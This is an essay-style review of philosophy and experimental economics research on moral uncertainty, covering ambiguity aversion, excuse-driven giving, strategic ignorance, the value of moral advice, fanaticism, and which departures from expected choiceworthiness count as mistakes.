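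This version is a more serious problem for Rowe and Voorhoeve, though only if the doctor is very averse to ambiguity. With α at 0.6, the unknown urn would be worth 32 at the second step, and she would choose it. A defender could also say she should choose the best plan at the start and stick to it. That reply was weak for "my favourite theory", because the person had to ignore what she had learned about morality. Here, the doctor learns nothing about the unknown urn from a first draw from the known one, so she has less reason to abandon her plan.

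Jabarian also asks why a doctor should impose her own caution on a patient who would happily take the unknown odds. Rowe and Voorhoeve permit ambiguity aversion but don't require it, so they could agree that a doctor who knows Ann's wishes should follow them. The philosophy blog PEA Soup hosted a discussion of their article and Jabarian's critique in May 2019, according to the Kellogg Center for Philosophy, Politics, and Economics. Rowe and Voorhoeve don't seem to have published a formal reply.

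Many people avoid the unknown urn in the two-draw case. Jabarian and Lazarus offered a $3 prize for a match and asked 708 American participants how much each gamble was worth to them. They put the share who preferred the known urn at 55 per cent in the paper's abstract and 45 per cent in its introduction. On average, participants valued the gamble with the known urn 8.5 per cent more highly.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason. When participants compared two unknown urns, they correctly preferred the one with the more uneven mix, yet they still favoured the known urn over an unknown one. However, Jabarian and Lazarus mention a similar experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues in which such choices became less common after participants watched explanatory videos. At least some people may dislike ambiguity even when it can't hurt them. Neither Hurwicz's rule nor Rowe and Voorhoeve's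 argument would explain that dislike.

### Testing vague moral credences

No published study seems to have tested how people choose when they don't know the probability that a moral view is right. One of the closest recent studies, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), examines how people respond to others' apparent certainty. It distinguishes this from moral uncertainty, which concerns competing views within one person.

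The three-option example suggests a test. A researcher could look for people whose credence in view 1 centres on 0.6 but who differ in how firmly they hold it. The table shows what three kinds of people would choose if none of them were averse to moral risk.

| Credence in view 1 | Neutral about ambiguity | Goes by the lowest expected value | Strongly dislikes ambiguity itself |
|---|---|---|---|
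| Firmly 0.6 | B | B | B |
| Between 0.5 and 0.7 | B | B | C |
| Between 0.4 and 0.8 | B | C | C |

The middle row corresponds to the two-draw gamble because B is better than C at every credence in the range. A person averse to moral risk might choose C in all three rows, so the researcher would need to check whether choices change as credences become vaguer.

It is difficult to make participants' moral credences vaguer in an experiment. A researcher could tell some participants that 60 of 100 philosophers accept view 1, and others that somewhere between 40 and 80 do. But participants might be unsure about what philosophers think rather than about morality, especially if they believe that other people's standards determine which moral claims are true. It may be better to ask participants for the lowest and highest credence they would find reasonable. The researcher could then compare their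 choices on a question they have thought about for years and on one that is new to them.

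## The view that people use doubt to excuse or avoid a choice

People might use moral doubt to excuse a choice or to avoid making one, and the rules for moral uncertainty describe neither reaction. A diner who wants the steak could use her doubt about eating meat as a reason to order it, telling herself that nobody knows whether it is wrong. She could also avoid the choice by letting a friend order for both of them.

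Most research on excuses concerns doubts about outcomes, such as whether a donation will do any good, so it is indirect evidence about moral uncertainty.

### Caution that depends on whose money it is

Someone who says they won't donate because the charity might waste the money may be cautious, or may just want to keep the money. To separate these motives, *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) compares how people respond to the same risk when their own money is at stake and when it isn't.

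Exley first found out how much money for the American Red Cross each of 100 Stanford students valued as much as $10 for themselves. The median was $16, excluding students who would not give up $10 even if the Red Cross got $30. The students then chose between lotteries, such as an even chance of $16 for the Red Cross, and guaranteed amounts. The guaranteed money went to the Red Cross in some choices and to the student in others.

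Suppose a student finds this lottery as good as $8 for the Red Cross, which is half of $16. Since $16 for the Red Cross is worth $10 of her own money to her, she should also find the lottery about as good as $5 for herself. If she gives it up for $4, she is treating the risk as more serious because the alternative is her own money. The table shows how much students valued lotteries with an even chance of paying out, as a percentage of how much they valued the same prize without risk.

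| Lottery | Certain amount goes to the same recipient | Certain amount goes to the other recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the Red Cross | About 50% | About 40% |
| Pays the student | About 50% | About 60% |

Students treated risks to the charity's money and to their own alike when they didn't have to choose between the two. When they did have to choose, they became more cautious about the charity's risk and less cautious about their own, and both changes left them with more money. Even a 5 per cent chance that the Red Cross would get nothing lowered the value students placed on its lottery by 32 per cent when the alternative was money for themselves, compared with 8 per cent when the alternative also went to the Red Cross.

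Distrust of the charity or the experimenter might explain the first row of the table but not the second, where the risk affects only the student. Exley also found that, in a separate task, students who used risk in this way were more likely to avoid information about how their choices affected others. The pattern appeared again in a smaller study that replaced the Red Cross with another student.

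In *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019) used the same method with 200 people in France and added lotteries with unknown probabilities. The table shows by how many percentage points the value of a lottery rose or fell when the certain amount went to the other recipient. The last column leaves out participants who would not give up €10 even if the charity got €30.

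| Lottery | All 178 participants analysed | Without the 71 who never gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the participant, known odds | +28 | +17 |
| Pays the participant, unknown odds | +30 | +21 |
| Pays the charity, known odds | −9 | −3 |
| Pays the charity, unknown odds | −7 | −1 |

The last column is probably the better guide. Someone who would give up €10 only if the charity got €100 would value an even chance of €10 for herself at about €50 for the charity. The experiment never offered the charity more than €30, so she would choose her own lottery every time. The analysis would then record that risk hadn't lowered the lottery's value at all, although she had made no excuses. Garcia and colleagues point out that leaving such people out has a drawback too, since the least generous may also be the quickest to find excuses.

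Either way, participants clearly became more willing to take risks with their own money. The extra caution about the charity's risk was small and not statistically significant once the people who never gave were left out, which differs from what Exley found. Participants were no more inclined to use excuses when the odds were unknown than when they were known. Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber reported in 2010 that ambiguity made people more selfish, but part of their evidence came from participants' estimates of what their earlier choices had been worth to others, and people may remember their choices as more generous than they were.

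In *No moral wiggles in €5 and €1,000 dictator games under ambiguity*, Brañas-Garza, Kovářík and López (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. They asked 204 Spanish students how much of €5 they would give to a charity of their choice. If people use uncertainty as an excuse, the students should have given less when they were unsure of receiving the money. Students who first decided about €5 they were sure to receive gave 39.3 per cent on average. Those who first decided about €5 they might earn later in the session, without knowing how likely that was, gave 50.8 per cent.

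But the uncertainty in this design gave students little excuse to keep a larger share, because if a student failed to earn the €5, neither she nor the charity would get any of it. In Exley's study, only one of the two options was risky, so a student could point to that risk when she chose the other. It may also have been easier for students to promise part of the €5 because they didn't have it yet.

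Brañas-Garza and colleagues object that studies like Exley's pay participants for only one or two randomly selected choices, which adds uncertainty of its own. It does, but this uncertainty was the same whoever received the certain amount, so it can't easily explain why the answers differed. Exley also notes that each choice had less than a 0.2 per cent chance of counting. Students who treated the whole experiment as a single lottery should hardly have noticed a further 5 per cent risk.

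### When doubt makes people more considerate

Doubt about how badly someone will suffer seems to have the opposite effect from doubt about whether anyone will. *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior* (Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a person who goes to work with flu. She may be unsure both whether she will infect a colleague and how ill the colleague would become.

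In their first study, 833 online participants could take 100 cents and leave a stranger with 10, or take 85 cents each. Some participants learned that the stranger was poor, some that the stranger was rich, and some that the stranger might be poor, rich or in between. The rest learned nothing about the stranger's income. Participants shared about as often with a stranger who might be poor as with one who was certainly poor, and more often than with a rich stranger or one they knew nothing about. In a later study, not knowing whether the stranger was an introvert or an extrovert made no difference, so the effect apparently depended on the possible harm. People who imagined having a contagious flu also said they would be more likely to stay at home if their colleagues might be vulnerable.

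Kappes and colleagues conclude that people err on the side of caution when they don't know how badly someone will be affected. But people could make the same choices by weighing each possibility by its probability. Suppose a participant sees sharing as a sacrifice of 15 points, and thinks it does 60 points of good if the stranger is poor and 10 if the stranger is rich. If the chances are even, sharing does 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 points of good on average, so she shares. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the stranger is poor, it does 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 points of good on average, which equals her sacrifice, so she could choose either option. In the fourth study, participants shared significantly more than a control group when the chance of poverty was 50 per cent, but not when it was 10 per cent. People who went by the worst case would have shared just as much at 10 per cent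 as at 50 per cent.

Participants who knew nothing about the stranger's income shared less, which is odd because they had at least as much reason to worry that the stranger might be poor. In the last study, uncertainty about income increased sharing only when the instructions explicitly mentioned it. People may not think about a stranger's needs until someone mentions them, just as diners may not think about the cow when they order steak.

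These studies concern factual uncertainty, but moral doubts can differ in a similar way. A diner may be unsure whether animals matter morally at all, or be sure that they do but unsure how much. If people treat moral doubts like factual ones, she might use the first doubt as an excuse to order the steak, and the second might make her more careful.

### Choosing not to know

A person can also stay in doubt by not looking for an answer. Kappes and colleagues used a game that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang introduced in 2007. The participant knows that option A will pay her 100 cents and option B 85. A coin toss decides whether a stranger will get 10 cents from A and 85 from B, or 85 from A and 10 from B. She can find out which it is for free before choosing. Someone who wanted to treat the stranger fairly would look. A participant who doesn't look can take the 100 cents and hope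 that the stranger gets 85.

Participants were much less likely to look and then make the considerate choice in this game than to make it when they could see the consequences from the start. Half of those who looked would have found that A was best for both people, so even a completely selfish participant who looked had a 50% chance of counting as considerate. The drop therefore probably comes mostly from people who didn't look.

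In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments, with 6,531 participants in total. When participants could choose whether to learn how their decision would affect others, 40 per cent did not find out. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people had this option than when they were told the consequences. People who chose to find out were more generous than people who were told automatically, as one would expect if less generous people tended not to look, though some participants may just have been inattentive or in a hurry.

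This is indirect evidence too, because the missing information was about payoffs. The equivalent for moral uncertainty would be a diner who won't read an article on the ethics of eating meat because it might convince her that eating meat is wrong.

Researchers could adapt Exley's design to test whether people use moral doubt itself as an excuse. Suppose a donor considers $16 for malaria nets as good as $10 for herself, and is unsure whether the suffering of shrimp matters. If she finds $16 for a shrimp charity as good as $8 for malaria nets, she should also find it about as good as $5 for herself, because she values money for nets at about five-eighths of money for herself. If she would take just $3 for herself over the shrimp donation, she gives her doubt more weight when her own money is at stake. The researchers would have to tell participants exactly what the shrimp charity would achieve,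 so that their only doubt was about how much it mattered.

### Declining to choose

Some people avoid the decision rather than look for an excuse. Exley cites experiments in which people delegated a choice or stayed away from situations where they might have to give. People who can't stay away may still refuse to pick a side. In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), Duncan McElfresh and colleagues asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and gave some of them the option to flip a coin instead.

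The descriptions of the patients settled the facts, so any remaining doubt was likely to be about which differences between patients should count. The study is therefore direct but weak evidence about moral uncertainty. People may flip a coin for several reasons, and McElfresh and colleagues modelled three of them mathematically. The patients may seem almost equally deserving, both options may seem too bad (or too good) to choose between, or one patient may have the stronger claim in one respect and the other patient in another. Only the last is much like being torn between two moral views. A participant might also flip the coin because she is convinced that both patients deserve an equal chance, in which case she isn't undecided.

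Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness flips a coin only if the options are exactly tied. A small change to the case could test for a tie. Suppose a participant flips a coin between an older patient with three children and a younger one with none. The researcher then tells her that the younger patient would live a month longer with the kidney than first stated. If the options were tied, she should now choose the younger patient. If she still flips, she may be unable to compare the two claims, or she may think fairness requires a lottery.

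Even people who do choose don't always give the same answer. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues gave participants the same questions about kidneys in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, though the rate varied a great deal from person to person. They changed their answers more often in cases that they found difficult and that took them longer to decide.

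This instability might reflect moral doubt. In the three-option example, A and B are equally good at a credence of 0.75 in view 1. Someone whose credence drifts between 0.7 and 0.8 from day to day would switch between them, while someone who stayed near 0.6 would always choose B. But people might also change their answers because they misread a question, or because the patients are so similar that a mood can decide the answer. The rate of change alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Someone with credence 0.85 in one view who chose by a lottery weighted by her credences would give the other answer 15 per cent of the time, which is within the range Boerstler and colleagues found.

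### What moral advice is worth

In one of Theisen's studies, a third of the answers named listening to experts as the way to resolve a moral doubt. *Charitable Giving under Normative Uncertainty* (Costa-Gomes and Schoenegger, 2023) tested how expert advice on a moral question affects donors. It is one of the few direct studies of behaviour under moral doubt, since the donors were unsure about values. According to Schönegger's thesis *Moral decision-making* (2023), donors undervalued the advice, although it could change their donations and make them less uncertain.

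Judging whether a donor undervalues advice requires knowing how much it should be worth to her. Jane, the donor torn between deworming and soup kitchens, has credence 0.6 in view 1, which favours deworming, and 0.4 in view 2, which favours soup kitchens. On each view, a dollar is worth 5 if given to the favoured cause and 1 if given to the other. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness without advice, she gives all $100 to deworming, for an expected total of 340.

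Suppose she can pay an adviser who always knows which view is right. Each dollar she has left will then be worth 5. If a fee of f dollars comes out of her $100 donation, the total is 5 × (100 − f). This is more than 340 as long as f is below 32, so she should be willing to pay up to $32 for the advice. An adviser who is sometimes wrong is worth less. If he names the right view 80 per cent of the time, a dollar that follows his advice is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 on average.

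| How often the adviser is right | Value of each dollar that follows the advice | Most that Jane should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | $32 |
| 80% | 4.2 | $19 |
| 70% | 3.8 | $11 |
| 60% | 3.4 | $0 |

Jane should pay nothing for an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time, because that is no better than her own judgement. So a donor who won't pay for a philosopher's opinion may simply doubt that philosophers are reliable. She may have good reason to doubt their reliability if she thinks that moral questions are about her own deepest values.

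Jane's reaction to the advice can show how reliable she thinks it is. If she thinks the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, her credence in view 1 should rise from 0.6 to about 0.86 when he endorses it, and fall to about 0.27 when he endorses view 2. If her credence moves this much but she would have paid only a dollar to hear him, she has undervalued the advice by her own standards.

Low demand for advice would fit the view that people look for excuses, since an expert might tell them to give more. It would also fit the view that people follow a single moral theory. A follower of "my favourite theory" would pay nothing even for perfect advice. She finds view 1 most plausible, and on that view giving all $100 to deworming is already the best she can do, so advice could only cost her money or lead her to donate elsewhere.

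The figures in the table depend on applying each view only to the cases in which it is right. Suppose instead that each view is applied to the whole plan of following a perfect adviser for free. On View 1, the plan is worth 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340, because the money that goes to soup kitchens is mostly wasted. On View 2, it is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 500 = 260. Weighted by Jane's credences, the plan is worth 308, less than the 340 she can get without advice. Applied in this way, the formula for expected choiceworthiness implies that she should refuse free advice that is never wrong.

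Russell (2021) raises this problem in *The Value of Normative Information* and illustrates it with a doubt about risk. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her, or exchange it for an even chance of a mug worth 96. She thinks it equally likely that she should go by expected value and that she should be risk-averse, valuing gambles by Buchak's formula with r(p) = p². An oracle offers to tell her which is right. By the standard calculation, consulting the oracle is worth 31, but taking the gamble without asking is worth 36.

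Russell considers a revised rule under which each theory judges only the cases where it is correct. If expected value is the right standard, Rita will learn this and take the gamble, which is worth 48. If risk aversion is right, she will keep the sticker, worth 32. Consulting the oracle is then worth 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 32 = 40, so she should ask. This seems the more sensible way to value advice, but Russell also shows that, in general, a person can't consistently prefer to learn the answers to all moral questions and also to all factual ones. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to moral information. Russell thinks the argument that such information is valuable because it raises expected choiceworthiness works in some cases but not in general.

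### Learning what other people think

People hear other people's verdicts more often than expert opinions, and usually without the arguments behind them. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* tested how much such verdicts matter. The 2,159 participants each read two of 135 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one conflict, the writer had not told their partner about being a millionaire. Participants said whether the writer was at fault and how confident they were. Most then learned something about the forum users' verdicts, and everyone answered again.

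In the table, a judgment counts as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident. The last column excludes participants who were already fully confident.

| What participants learned | Judgments that weakened | Judgments that strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
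| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How many people were on each side | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Among participants who learned only how many people were on each side, 27.3 per cent of judgments weakened if the participant was in the minority, compared with 7.9 per cent if in the majority. Among those who learned only how certain each side was, 18.5 per cent weakened if the other side was more certain than their own, compared with 5.3 per cent if it was not.

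When participants saw both kinds of information, the certainty of people who agreed with them still seemed to protect their judgments, but the certainty of people who disagreed had no clear effect. This could be another form of self-serving reasoning, in which people accept confidence as evidence only when it supports their own view. The experiment can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as participants paying less attention to the other side.

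This is only weak direct evidence about moral uncertainty, because the participants had heard one side of a quarrel and may have been unsure about what the writer left out. It is also unclear how far the majority verdict should have moved them. Like the opinion of Jane's adviser, it is worth following only if its source is reliable enough. Reddit users may be poor guides to objective moral facts but better guides to their society's standards, which many people think determine what is right.

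The seriousness of a case had no consistent effect on whether participants changed their judgments. They did so about as often for minor breaches of etiquette as for serious harms, though some of the groups of cases compared were small. They also had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Someone who decides that the secret millionaire behaved badly has only revised her opinion of a stranger. If she were keeping a similar secret herself, that judgment would give her a reason to confess, so she might dismiss it more readily.

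## Which departures are mistakes

A person who strictly prefers option C in the three-option example, or who offers a dollar for advice worth $19 to her, departs from the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. She has made a mistake only if that rule is the right standard for her choice, or if her choice conflicts with a standard she accepts. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule is right. Researchers can more easily study whether people meet their own standards, though the best-known experiments on this use gambles for money rather than moral choices.

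### The case for expected choiceworthiness

The usual argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness is that people should handle moral uncertainty as they handle factual uncertainty, and that the right way to handle factual uncertainty is to maximise expected value (Kaczmarek and Lloyd, *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*).

Cases like the following support the premise about factual uncertainty. A hundred miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and a rescuer has no idea which. If she blocks the right shaft, all of them will live. If she blocks the wrong one, all of them will die, and if she blocks neither, ten will die. Blocking either shaft saves 50 people on average and blocking neither saves 90, so nearly everyone agrees that she should block neither, even though she can be certain that blocking the right shaft would be better.

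In support of the other premise, Makins points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that nobody uses separate theories of choice for the weather, elections and financial markets. Anyone who thinks moral doubt needs its own theory has to argue for that. People also wear seat belts although they don't expect to crash, and it seems just as sensible to take some care over acts that are probably fine but might be seriously wrong.

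MacAskill and Ord defend the rule only for cases in which every view implies how much better one option is than another, and those amounts can be compared between views. Many moral views don't meet these conditions.

### Views without a common scale

Makins notes that the Ten Commandments don't give remembering the Sabbath a value of 10 and coveting a neighbour's wife a value of −50. They don't even rank the two. A Kantian likewise has no reason to think murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

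Even if both views come with numbers, the exchange rate between them can decide the result. In the three-option example, a point on view 2 was worth the same as a point on view 1. Suppose it is worth k points instead. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are

- A: 6 − 4k
- B: 2.4 + 3.2k
- C: 3 + 2k

B has the highest total if k is above 0.5, and A has the highest if k is below it. At exactly 0.5, all three are worth 4. Someone who chooses A may therefore be maximising expected choiceworthiness at a different exchange rate, and an observer can't call her choice a mistake without showing that her rate is wrong. But C never has a higher total than both A and B, so strictly preferring C breaks the rule at any exchange rate.

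The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several ways to set the exchange rate between moral views. One is to use a value the views share. A person torn between maximising welfare and maximising a mix of welfare and beauty can assume that a unit of welfare is worth the same on both views. This doesn't help with views that share no values. Another way is to give each view equal influence by scaling its values to have the same spread. If she does this separately for each choice, the exchange rate changes from one choice to the next, and she can end up with a series of choices that is worse on every view than another she could have made. If she does it once for all possible options, she needs a way to measure that enormous set, and there is no obvious way to do so.

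Makins would replace the views' values with the person's desires. The person asks how much she would want each option if a given view were right, and since all the answers are her desires, they share a scale. Makins describes a lottery winner with credence 0.4 in an impartial view and 0.6 in one that favours her family. On the impartial view, giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to relatives 10. On the family view, the values are 40 and 60. The standard rule gives the charity 424 and the relatives 40. But suppose that, even if the impartial view were right, she would want to help the charity only a little more, say 70 against 50, and that her desires if the family view were right are still 40 and 60. The relatives then score higher, with 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56 against 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 for the charity.

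This solves the problem of scale, but it means that a person who hardly cares about morality can ignore a grave possible wrong without being irrational. Makins accepts this and adds that such a person may still deserve moral criticism. An observer would also need to know a person's desires before judging her choice a mistake.

### When a tiny credence decides

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person lies collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. A utilitarian view favours the left room, where the robot would save two people on average. A deontological view, which treats saving a person in plain danger as close to an absolute duty, favours the right room.

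| Room | Utilitarian view (credence 0.99) | Deontological view (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against a view with 99 per cent of the credence. It would go left only if the credence in the deontological view fell below about one in 9,000. This problem is called fanaticism, and Szabo and colleagues prove that the rule is as prone to it as their definition allows. One alternative they propose ranks options by their median value, weighted by credence. With only two views, the median is the value on the more credible one, so the robot goes left, as it would under "my favourite theory". It would still go left if the credences were 0.51 and 0.49, however much was at stake on the less credible view.

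Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can reply that tiny probabilities cause the same problem when only the facts are uncertain. Ignoring them requires an arbitrary cut-off, and many small risks can add up to a large one. There is even an argument for basing a choice on a tiny probability. Suppose a donor can either give a benefit to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would gain more from the gamble, so each should prefer it. Yet choosing the gamble means giving up a certain good for something that will almost certainly never happen. The intuition against fanaticism therefore conflicts with the intuition that the donor should choose what each person should prefer, which is hard to give up. A person who refuses to let a credence of 0.01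 settle her choice holds a view that some respected thinkers share.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that maximising expected choiceworthiness leaves almost no room for good acts that are optional. In their example, a bystander can save five strangers from a trolley by putting her legs in its path. She is confident that this would be admirable but not required, though she has some credence in a more demanding view. Unless the two options tie, the rule either requires the sacrifice or forbids it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd would instead give each option two values, one for how strongly her reasons require it and one for how strongly they justify it. On the common-sense view, refusing might have a requiring strength of 0.5 and a justifying strength of 10, while rescuing has 5 for both. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative,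 so both are permissible. They then weight these strengths by her credence in each view. If they are right, a person who does less than the best may not have made a mistake.

Côté (2023) makes the most sweeping objection in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. Starting from very minimal definitions of a moral theory, Côté argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined, and that any theory of choice under moral uncertainty, including the rival rules, must give pathological results. Anyone can still calculate it for two views and three options, so the rule may remain usable in small cases. But if every general rule fails somewhere, breaking one isn't enough to show that a person has made a mistake.

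### Whether moral doubt matters at all

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the idea that people should act on their credences in moral views. Weatherson argues that a person who does so must be motivated by doing right, whatever that turns out to be, and that this is a kind of fetish. A good person, he says, cares about an animal's pain or a friend's feelings. But a diner who doesn't know whether a chicken's pain matters can't simply care about what matters. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also think there is something conscientious about a person who does what she believes is right.

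Harman argues that sincere moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing if people's moral beliefs determined what they ought to do, and that it doesn't excuse it. Most participants in Theisen and Andow's study of blame seem to have agreed that such ignorance is no excuse. But doubt about whether an act is right can give someone a reason not to do it, even if confidence that it is right never excuses her for doing it.

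Abelard Podgorski's more technical reply concerns people whose moral and factual beliefs are connected. For example, suppose Jane, the donor torn between deworming and soup kitchens, has a credence of 0.5 in each view. An adviser she trusts completely has written the name of the correct view on a card she can't read. She can have $100 sent to the cause favoured by the view *not* on the card, or $30 to the cause favoured by the view on it. As before, a dollar is worth 5 if it goes to the right cause and 1 if it goes to the wrong one. Jane is certain that the $100 would go to the wrong cause and be worth 100, while the $30 would go to the right one and be worth 150.

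Suppose that view 1 is correct and that, as Weatherson and Harman propose, only her factual beliefs count. She thinks there is an even chance that the card names view 1. Judged by view 1, the $100 is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 500 = 300 on average, and the $30 is worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 30 = 90. The sums are the same if view 2 is correct. Either way, on their proposal she ought to choose the $100, which she knows to be the worse option. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this result, provided she judges each view on the assumption that it is correct.

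Weatherson also objects that if people should allow for doubts about morality, they should presumably allow for doubts about how to do so, and so on without end. Andrew Sepielli replies that taking some doubts into account may still be better than ignoring them all. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the competing rules for handling doubt converge on the same ranking of the options at higher levels of doubt.

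If Weatherson and Harman are right, whether the diner acts wrongly in ordering steak depends only on whether eating meat is wrong, not on how likely she thinks that is. A psychologist therefore couldn't identify her choice as a mistake without first settling the ethics of eating meat.

### Three tests

Because the rule is in dispute, a charge of error needs support that doesn't depend on it. Three tests are useful:

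- Wording or loss: the choice changes when only the wording or order of the options changes, or it leaves the person with something worse on every view she takes seriously.
- Second thoughts: she gives the choice up once she sees what it conflicts with.
- Disputed rule: the choice breaks only a rule that informed people dispute.

A choice that fits either of the first two descriptions is probably a mistake. If the only objection to a choice is that it breaks a disputed rule, that isn't enough to show it is a mistake, though it may still be one. Somebody disputes almost every rule, so a rule should count as disputed only if people still disagree about it after hearing the main arguments on both sides.

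The history of the Allais paradox shows why second thoughts and disputed rules need separate tests. In the usual version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

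A woman faces two choices, each between a safer and a riskier option, and a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prizes. In both choices, the safer option pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11, while the riskier one pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on tickets 2 to 11. Under either option, tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. According to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, tickets that pay the same under both options shouldn't affect her preference, so she should choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times.

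Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage broke this principle when he first saw the problem, then decided he had made an error. By the test of second thoughts, then, it was a mistake for Savage. Maurice Allais saw no mistake, and Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant the example as an argument about how a rational person should choose, not as a finding about how real people do.

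### What people do when they see the conflict

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave participants problems like Allais's and Ellsberg's, showed them arguments for and against their answers, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. The study had only 29 participants and the choices were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, got a similar result for Allais's problem with 147 people and real payments.

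*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) seems to have found the opposite. The researchers showed 110 people, mostly students, six general rules of choice, or axioms, and asked whether they wanted each rule applied to a decision or would rather decide themselves. About 85 per cent wanted any given axiom applied. Only about 10 per cent wanted this for rules that prescribed the reverse, so people weren't just agreeing to whatever the researchers offered. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they saw the rule and the choices side by side and could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both as they were.

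| Rule | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third option shouldn't reverse a choice between two others | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity (no circular preferences) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (close to the sure-thing principle) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (take the lottery with better chances throughout) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
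| The reversed rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Differences between the rows of this table account for part of the disagreement with Slovic and Tversky. Their problems concerned the sure-thing principle, and people corrected violations of a closely related principle, independence, much less often than they corrected circular choices. In a follow-up by Nielsen and Rehbeck with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence 31 per cent of the time, and changed them to fit its reverse just as often.

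Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data for each axiom. People reliably favoured the axiom over its reverse only for transitivity and the rule about third options. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the test for third options with 451 people online. Participants revised 21 per cent of their violations to fit the axiom and 7 per cent to fit its reverse. The difference is clear, but participants left most violations unchanged. Oddly, 51 per cent of them had endorsed the reversed rule, which suggests that many didn't understand it.

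The two experiments also differed in how participants were led to reconsider. Slovic and Tversky's participants read arguments on both sides of a particular choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed a rule in the abstract, next to absurd reversed rules, and never read a reason to break it. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the reversed rules and displayed the lotteries so that participants could see a reason for breaking a rule, such as the regret of winning nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30. Participants could also revise all their choices, including those that fitted the rules.

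About 30 per cent of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were mistakes, meaning that people ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it. In the other 70 per cent, people rejected the axiom and kept breaking it. The exception was dominance, where mistakes and deliberate violations were about equally common.

Participants in this research chose between amounts of money and were unsure only which they would get, not which moral view was right, so the results aren't even indirect evidence in the sense used here. They do suggest which arguments might persuade someone with moral doubts. If C is as good as the lottery between A and B that matches it on each view, preferring C to both A and B conflicts with independence, and people often decide to accept that kind of conflict. They might be quicker to give up the circular trades that "my favourite option" can produce.

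### Verdicts on six patterns

The table applies the tests to the patterns from earlier sections. Most of the evidence behind it is indirect or comes from gambles for money.

| Pattern | Wording or loss | Second thoughts | Disputed rule only | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a favourite theory | Worse on every view in some plans | Untested | In most single choices | In those plans |
| Compromise | Worse on every view if a better trade exists | Untested | In cases like option C | If it misses such a trade |
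| Risk aversion | Changes with wording in choices about lives | People mostly keep Allais choices | When it is stable | The part due to wording |
| Ambiguity aversion | Changes with wording; gives up better odds in the two-draw bet | People mostly keep Ellsberg choices | When it is stable | The part due to wording, and the two-draw bet |
| Excuses | Can lead to losing trades | Untested | No | Probably |
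| Undervalued advice | Not shown | Untested | Partly | Unproven |

"My favourite theory" fails the test of loss in Gustafsson's case, where following it has a lower expected value on both views than doing the opposite. In a single choice, however, the option it selects is best on at least one view, so the complaint that it ignores the stakes depends on comparing stakes across moral views, which Gracely and others reject.

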